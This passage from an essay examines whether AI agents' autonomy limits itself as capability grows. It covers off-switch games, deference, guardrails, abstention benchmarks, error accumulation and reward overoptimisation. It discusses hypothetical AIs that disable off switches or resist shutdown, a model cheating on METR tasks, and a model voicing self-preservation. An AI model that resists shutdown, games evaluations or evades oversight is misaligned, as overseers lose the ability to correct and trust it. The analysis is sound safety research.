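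Thornley replies that neutral agents can still be useful once deployed, because they behave like agents that are certain they cannot affect when they will be shut down. They would still prepare for a long run if one was likely. They would do worse mainly when they could have delayed their own shutdown, and their operators can often grant the extra time instead. But an operator has to know that the extra time is worth granting, and a neutral coding agent that needs another hour to fix a serious fault might not take even a minute to ask for it.

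A goal with a deadline would avoid some of this loss. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* mentions David Dalrymple's proposal for agents that care about results only up to a certain time and prefer to shut down after it. Such an agent could make full use of the time it had. But it would stop because of the date, so a more capable agent would stop no sooner than a weak one.

Thorstad's objection matters more as agents improve, because the more an agent could achieve with another hour, the more its developer loses by making it indifferent to having that hour. Neutrality might hold at every level of ability in an agent that has it, but developers have more reason to leave it out of the next model as agents become more capable.

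## Does uncertainty make an AI stop and ask, and does that fade as it learns more?

An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to stop and ask, because somebody else might catch a mistake in its plan. Stuart Russell has built a research programme on this idea at the University of California, Berkeley. Unlike short horizons and neutrality, doubt gives an agent a motive to leave its off switch alone. But that motive weakens as the doubt shrinks, and a more capable agent will usually have less doubt.

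### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

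Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1.5 otherwise. Acting without asking has an expected value of p − 1.5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 60%. If the person vetoes every bad action and no good ones, asking has an expected value of p, because each veto turns a loss of 1.5 into 0. Asking is then worth 1.5(1 − p) more than acting. If the person also blocks 5% of good actions, the value of asking falls to 0.95p.

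| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect overseer | Value of asking one who blocks 5% of good actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| 99% | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.941 |

With a perfect overseer, asking gains 0.15 when the robot is 90% sure and only 0.015 when it is 99% sure. With the imperfect overseer, asking still helps at 90% but loses about 0.03 at 99%, and the robot stops asking once it is about 97% sure. If greater capability makes the robot more certain, the feedback is positive rather than self-limiting.

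The robot keeps asking for longer when the stakes are higher. If the penalty for a bad action were 150 instead of 1.5, it would keep asking the same imperfect overseer until it was 99.97% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For a person who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

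incentive to ask = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of approving rises, on average, for each extra unit of value. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which grows with the robot's doubt. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows where to go and the toddler's judgement is poor.

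A designer could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but that would make it less useful. In one set of simulations, the robot was most valuable when its doubt matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to remove the doubt that makes the robot ask.

The off switch is mainly for cases where a robot's confidence is misplaced. If its confidence is accurate, it may be right for the robot to ask less as it learns more. When it is 99% sure, it will be wrong only once in a hundred times, and constant questions have drawbacks too.

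### When the robot misjudges people

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot might not ask even if its designers have made it unsure. In an example adapted from Russell, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. But Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance of such an error is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

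If Rob were less sure of the booking's value, asking would still be the better choice at a much higher risk of a misleading answer. For example, if Rob thought the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking would be worth 10 and asking would be worth 18. Asking would then remain better until the chance of a misleading answer reached about 31%.

Neth also questions whether an AI will always value information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation if the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real AI should expect to make some mistakes. An AI designed to give extra weight to the worst case may also avoid information because it might be misled.

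Even an AI that values information might not defer. If Alice's answers mislead 2% of the time, Rob can listen to her and then make the booking even if she refuses. One reply to Neth is that this is sensible, because a refusal from Alice is quite likely to be an error. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to work without designers having to describe human wishes correctly, and now they have to give the AI correct initial beliefs about those wishes instead.

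An AI that knows something its overseer doesn't has another reason not to ask. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code works on. If the AI always asks, a person with the older version will always refuse, even when the code would have worked, because the wrong code would crash the computer. The AI can do better by sometimes running the code without asking, even though both sides are rational and want the same thing.

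Greater capability probably widens this gap in knowledge. In the first example, if the overseer could no longer follow the robot's reasons and blocked 20% of good actions instead of 5%, the robot would stop asking at 88% confidence instead of 97%.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a person's goals from what the person does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when the AI's code contains an error. In one example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the bad outcome at +54. A robot with this error rates the risky option above the safe one whatever the person wants, so no instruction can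 change its choice, not even an instruction to shut down. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which is an average loss of 2.5, more than the 2 the robot can gain at best.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown command solves this version of the problem. The person can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can take a route on which the command doesn't work, it will, and the expected loss returns. Carey argues for designs whose safety depends on something small that engineers can verify, such as a single shutdown module (which would be an outside trip), rather than on all of an AI's beliefs and values.

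Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left errors of this kind to future work. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a problem that correct code wouldn't fix. An AI can be unsure which utility function (a set of scores for outcomes) describes a person and still assume that one exists. If some human values can't be weighed on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, the AI is trying to learn a function that doesn't exist.

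### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, concerns what happens when the AI finishes learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, but doesn't know which. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples.

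Suppose the AI considers the two theories of its goal equally likely and scores 1 for satisfying the right one. If it guesses, it can expect 0.5. If it lets the programmer shut it down, people will pursue what they actually want, and the AI might expect that to score 0.6, which makes shutting down better than guessing. But the AI can also resist shutdown, find out which theory is right and act on it, for a score near 1. If its true goal is to make some kind of office supplies, and people want nothing of the sort, its uncertainty about the details doesn't protect them.

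Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten quotes Russell's reply that continuing to observe is itself an action. If the AI isn't certain that people will accept further observation, for instance because it uses scarce resources, the AI should ask about that too. If continuing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no reason to object. Russell adds that the paperclip example works only because the AI began by giving every other human goal a probability of zero, which a competent designer would avoid. He also says that an AI whose final view of human wishes was slightly wrong, but still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, would probably do better for them than they could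 do alone.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI will stop asking once further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that an AI that can foresee this point has a reason to protect itself now. He also expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could settle on a badly wrong view of human wishes that no evidence would correct. Russell thinks good initial beliefs can prevent this, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to write them. On both views, the AI's own reason to defer shrinks as it learns, so the feedback in the off-switch result is positive. If Russell is right, the AI no longer needs an off switch by the time it has lost its incentive to defer.

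*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, the wider class of problems in which an AI helps a person whose goals it has to infer. The method worked in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. This partly answers the complaint that nobody could train an AI this way, but helping in Minecraft is not evidence that the AI would accept shutdown.

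*The Oversight Game* also describes a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It ranks an agent's objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can compensate for a loss on a higher one. If obedience ranked first, it would have the absolute priority that Thorstad's defence of obedient agents requires. Extra ability would not weaken the agent's obedience, so the feedback would be zero rather than negative.

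### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues want to reverse the trend, so that extra computing power makes an AI safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. One part generates theories that fit the data, and another uses them to answer questions. One possible use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

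The argument for the reversed trend is that the training task has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data, and more computing power brings the system closer to it. By contrast, an agent trained for reward may use extra computing power to find better ways to exploit a badly specified reward. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power, and that somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results.

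Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how a guardrail could put an upper limit on the risk when the true theory of the world is unknown. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. Averaging the members' predictions is dangerous if the one who foresees harm is outvoted. Always believing the most alarmed member would be safe but would block almost everything. As a compromise, they multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, and rely on the theory with the highest product.

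Suppose three theories make different predictions about one action.

| Theory | Harm it predicts | Plausibility now | Product now | Plausibility with more data | Product with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 0.009 | 99.9% | 0.00999 |
| B | 50% | 9% | 0.045 | 0.09% | 0.00045 |
| C | 100% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

At first, theory B has the highest product, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 50% and blocks the action. A plausibility-weighted average would have estimated it at 6.4%. If theory A is true, further data make theory A dominant, the guardrail's estimate falls to 1%, and it allows the action. If theory B is true, further data favour theory B, and the guardrail keeps blocking the action.

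The proof covers a case where each observation is an independent sample from the same source. It shows that the true risk is never above the estimate after enough observations, but it doesn't establish how many are enough. If theory C were true in this example, the first estimate of 50% would be far too low. The true theory must also be among those the system considers, with a plausibility above zero. The system needs enough computing power to estimate the plausibilities well, and somebody has to supply information about what counts as harm. An agent might also find a way to cause harm that the system records as harmless.

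Yudkowsky's objection to Russell applies here too, since a system that starts by ruling out the truth will never learn it. But people may find it easier to describe harm than to describe everything they value, and a mistake in a guardrail doesn't by itself give the system a motive to resist correction.

Even if the guardrail works, it is an external shutdown system with an unusually good sensor, not a negative coefficient in the agent. A more capable agent may propose more dangerous actions, and the guardrail may then stop it more often, but only if the guardrail improves at least as fast as the agent and the operator leaves it switched on.

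### The pessimistic agent

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed building caution into the agent itself. Their pessimistic agent, another mathematical ideal, gathers the most plausible theories of the world until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those theories. It can also let a human mentor choose an action, and tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to achieve more than the agent's own worst-case forecast.

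With a share of 95%, the agent in the example above would at first have to consider both A and B, and plan for a 50% chance of harm. The method is meant to prevent events that have never happened before. As far as the agent can tell from its observations, such an event could end all future reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent gives this possibility enough weight to avoid causing the event. Their proof requires a set of theories that includes both the truth and theories in which reward ends, and the exact agent would need far too much computation to run.

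Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's chance of asking its mentor falls towards zero, while the agent comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, much like the agent in the sealed room. With the extra data in the table, theory A alone covers 95% of the probability, so the agent stops planning for the harm that B predicts. It still avoids unprecedented events, which can restrain it even after it has stopped asking. But a developer can weaken this restraint by lowering the share of probability that the agent has to consider, and has a reason to, because a less pessimistic agent gets more done.

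### Do models decline to answer when they should?

Current language models can also say when they lack information, though they are not built like the robot in the off-switch game. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. Unlike in a shutdown test, nobody tells the model to stop, so it has to detect the problem itself. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

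The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. The researchers made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting the text before the final question in ordinary ones. A model was counted as abstaining if it said it didn't know, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

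Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at nearly the same average rate, although larger models generally do better on standard benchmarks. On that evidence, greater capability has almost no effect on how often a model abstains.

Training two models for step-by-step reasoning reduced how often they abstained by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where this training helps most. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact, or expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer usually improved their accuracy but reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixed the underlying weakness.

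A plausible explanation is that this training rewards correct final answers. A model gets no reward for saying "I don't know", while a guess is sometimes right. When the researchers tested a series of models after each stage of training, they found that the stage that rewarded checkable answers reduced abstention. If so, the positive sign comes from the choice of rewards rather than from capability itself, and developers could change it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this. It finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem has a solution but don't use that information when responding, and it proposes a method that makes them abstain more often.

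The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, so its abstention rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its comparison between model sizes should stay relevant longer, because it showed that ability can increase greatly without an increase in restraint.

### When Claude Code pauses

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at real work instead of test questions. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. In a sample of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder.

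Claude itself classified the sessions, and the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to collect test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Some of these reasons, such as a missing password, have little to do with doubt about what the user wants. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and that product features may affect how often it stops.

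This doesn't establish negative feedback, because the difficulty of the task is rising, not the capability of the model. Suppose a model asks a question in 5% of turns on tasks it finds easy and 11% on tasks it finds hard. Its successor finds the old hard tasks easy, so it asks in only 5% of turns on them. If users respond by setting still harder tasks, the overall rate stays at 11%, and that rate wouldn't show that the newer model asks less about the same work. Anthropic didn't compare pauses between models, so its study can't show whether the feedback is negative or positive. To find out, researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks and check which pauses were justified.

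Other figures in the study suggest agents are working longer on their own. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests users' trust and ambition contributed to it, along with the models' ability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

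Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In its customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

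Asking too often can also make the answers worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Suppose the overseer in the first example still blocks 5% of good actions but is now so tired that they let 80% of bad ones through. For a robot that is 90% sure, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.03 from bad actions but loses 0.045 by blocking good ones, so the robot does better to act without asking.

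## Do accumulating errors bring long autonomous runs to a halt?

An agent's own mistakes might stop it even if it never pauses to ask. The longer it works alone, the more chances it has to make a mistake it can't recover from, so autonomy could limit itself without anyone designing a limit. The effect would come from the agent's own work and wouldn't depend on anyone judging danger correctly, two conditions that several other candidates fail. Its strength depends on how quickly errors build up and how far the error rate falls as models improve.

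### The constant-error model

Suppose every step of a task carries the same chance e of a fatal error, meaning one that ruins the whole task, and that errors at different steps are independent. The agent then gets through n steps with probability

(1 − e)^n

The half-life is the number of steps at which the agent has an even chance of still being on course.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Half-life |
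|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made this argument about language models in 2023. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of making a correct answer impossible. If that chance is constant, the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

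The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to errors that the model never corrects. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can still succeed if it runs the program, reads the error message and fixes the line. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten, its fatal error rate is 0.1%, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes the growth in what agents can do mainly to greater reliability and being better able to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

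### Half-lives

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, which measures models by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours refers to the expert's working time, not the model's, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

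Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error model to METR's data, measuring task length by the minutes a human would need instead of by steps. In this model, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

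Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data. His curves fit the data for six agents about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he compared the fits only by eye.

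People did better than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant error rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that pooling results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

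### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord withdrew the constant half-life in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis of the same data, which used a more flexible curve. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^((t / h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The best estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to a worker with a 50% horizon of one hour.

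| Length of task | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

If these curves describe what happens within a task, errors restrain long runs much less than LeCun's formula suggests, because an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't establish that the risk of failure falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half 60%. Agents then fail in 35% of first hours, 25% of second hours and 18% of third hours, even though the rate never changes within any task, because runs on the harder tasks tend to end sooner.

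METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures happened by chance at a constant rate, six runs of one of these tasks would all end the same way less than 7% of the time. Much of what looks like accumulating bad luck is therefore a fixed inability to do particular tasks, which limits what an agent can do more than how long it can keep going.

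Zhao used this agreement between runs to separate the two effects and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. These conclusions depend on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiment shows that this can be false.

In the experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, started from a given number and repeatedly multiplied and added, using numbers from two lists. Some versions of the task had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when tasks grew from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop in the first model and about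 half in the second.

So a long task can be harder from the start, which further limits long runs. But this limit was easy to remove. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, Qwen's error rate returned to that of a short task.

### How quickly time horizons are growing

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12. On the constant-error model, the chance of failure in each hour of human work fell from 51% to 6% in about a year.

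The latest figures are much less precise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test it. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 that January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The figures also depend on how METR treats cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted runs that involved cheating as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these three figures robust.

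*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further update that METR published in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models lag behind on work that needs judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

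Errors also interrupt real work sooner than these tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam says the gap is widening.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the trend than for its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Any restraint that errors provide on long runs has been weakening.

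### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails might be steadily pursuing the wrong result, or it might be doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. One that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both models are always off by 4, but only the first always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for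 the first model and 100% for the second.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Models reason longer partly because some questions are harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

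Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when total error falls. For example, if a larger model cuts squared bias from 16 to 1 and variance from 16 to 4, its total error falls from 32 to 5, while incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models were quicker to learn where to go than to learn to stay on course. The smaller models stalled when they reached a point where they could no longer follow the path, which is the closest these results come to a run halted by its own errors.

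Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, incoherence would give some protection against an agent that resists shutdown over many steps, because it would struggle to persist. But incoherence would also make obedience unreliable. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. Their study used tasks with clear right answers, and they warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

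Developers can reduce incoherence by averaging several attempts. With E attempts, variance falls to 1/E of its original value, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed for up to 32 attempts. Averaging works better for answering questions than for taking actions, because an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, which distracted Claude models more the longer they reasoned. The loss of accuracy doesn't make a model stop, so it resembles self-limiting feedback only in that it limits the benefit of further reasoning. Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express more concern for its own preservation.

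The researchers chose these tasks to expose the weakness. On ordinary science questions, Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning under a fixed budget may therefore be more a sign that the model is lost than a cause of its errors. Zhao's results from late 2026 fit this reading. Qwen3-8B wrote 195 tokens per step on the long arithmetic tasks and 144 on the short ones, and still made more mistakes on the long ones. But that model is small and dates from 2025, and the growth in time horizons suggests that leading models have become better at using long reasoning.

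### Optimising a learned reward too far

Training has its own limit when developers use a learned reward. People can't score every answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main model to score well on those predictions. The predictions are imperfect, and under hard optimisation the main model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates.

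Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting one large reward model stand in for people and training smaller ones to imitate it. In the simplest method, a model writes n answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers differ more from what the model would ordinarily write. If d measures that difference (formally, the square root of the KL divergence), true quality follows

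R = d × (α − β × d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the flaws take over. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 8 answers improves true quality by 0.80, and picking the best of about 150 improves it by 1.00, which is the peak. Picking the best of 22,000 improves it by only 0.75, less than picking from 8, even though the imitation's score rises throughout.

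Larger models wrote better answers, but the true quality of those answers peaked at about the same distance from the starting point as it did for smaller models. This suggests that capability doesn't change the strength of the effect. Developers can probably move the peak, because it depends on the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the peak as a function of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

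The limit applies to the model's usefulness, and only indirectly to its capability. After true quality peaks, the model still gets better at what training rewards, and nothing makes it less active. It has learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, much as GPT-5.6 Sol earned passing scores on METR's tasks by cheating. Training stops at the peak only if developers check true quality and decide to stop it. They have good commercial reasons to do so, as with model collapse.

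The effect might slow growth in areas where only people can judge the results. In coding and mathematics, developers can reward a model for passing tests or reaching the right answer. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with gains in both fields. Tests have flaws too, but developers can fix them without asking people to rate thousands of answers. There is no such test for choosing a research direction, which may be one reason judgement lags.

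### How well errors work as a brake

Errors somewhat restrain an agent of fixed ability. If a harmful plan needs 1,000 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each, the plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. This may be one reason why weak agents have not carried out long, complicated schemes. But with an error rate of 0.1%, the same plan succeeds 37% of the time. Running many copies also weakens the restraint. If 10,000 copies of the weaker agent each tried the plan independently, there would be a 35% chance that at least one succeeded, although the failures would probably alert somebody first.

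Accumulating errors therefore restrain an agent more as a run gets longer and less as its capability rises. The feedback on action is positive, because a more capable agent is more likely to still be on course and working after any given number of steps.

Developers can also remove much of the restraint without improving the model. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step task. If it works straight through, it succeeds 37% of the time. If the developer divides the task into ten parts, checks each part and allows three attempts at it, the success rate rises to 99% with about a tenth more work. This requires a reliable way to detect a failed part and a way to undo it. Software tasks often allow both, but a bank transfer, for example, may be impossible to undo. Customers pay for finished work, so developers have a strong reason to build such checks where they can.

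The most serious weakness is that a failed agent may not stop. In the constant-error model, "failure" means only that the task can no longer succeed. If the agent never notices its mistake, it keeps working to the end. With a 1% error rate and a 100-step task, it takes an average of 37 steps after its fatal mistake. An agent that picks the wrong database at step 40 could spend the remaining 60 steps editing it.

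Hot reactor fuel does no damage by capturing extra neutrons, but the error that ends an agent's run may be the accident people wanted to prevent. Better models don't necessarily make such accidents rarer. If the error rate falls tenfold and users set tasks ten times as long in response, errors will still end about the same share of tasks, and by then the agent may have access to more of the users' systems.

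## Do limits on energy, computing power and budgets make an AI stop?

Every AI model needs chips and electricity. Chips heat up when they work hard and slow down if they get too hot, which looks like the most literal counterpart to a reactor's fuel temperature coefficient. Developers and governments can also limit how much computing an AI may use. These limits can stop an AI, but nearly all of them act from outside it, like a reactor's emergency shutdown system, and a fixed limit allows a more capable AI every year.

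### What happens when a processor gets hot

A processor uses much of its power to switch transistors on and off. This switching power is roughly proportional to

V² × f

where V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Sensors on the chip measure its temperature. When it nears a limit set by the manufacturer, often somewhere between 85 and 100 °C, a control circuit lowers the clock speed and usually the voltage. If both fall by 20%, switching power falls by almost half (0.8³ = 0.51). Engineers call this thermal throttling. If the temperature keeps rising anyway, another circuit cuts the power.

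Without these controls, a hotter chip tends to use more power, which heats it further. This happens because transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leakage grows roughly exponentially with temperature. Suppose leakage rises by 2 watts per degree, and the chip warms by 0.1 °C for each extra watt. One extra watt then causes 0.2 watts of leakage, which causes another 0.04, and the total settles at 1.25 watts. If a fan fails and the chip warms by 0.6 °C per watt, each extra watt causes 1.2 more, and the temperature keeps rising. The ratio of each round of extra power to the one before it corresponds to k in a reactor.

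Transistors often switch more slowly when they're hot, but this doesn't reduce the chip's clock speed, which a separate timing circuit sets. If the transistors can't keep up with the clock, the chip makes errors.

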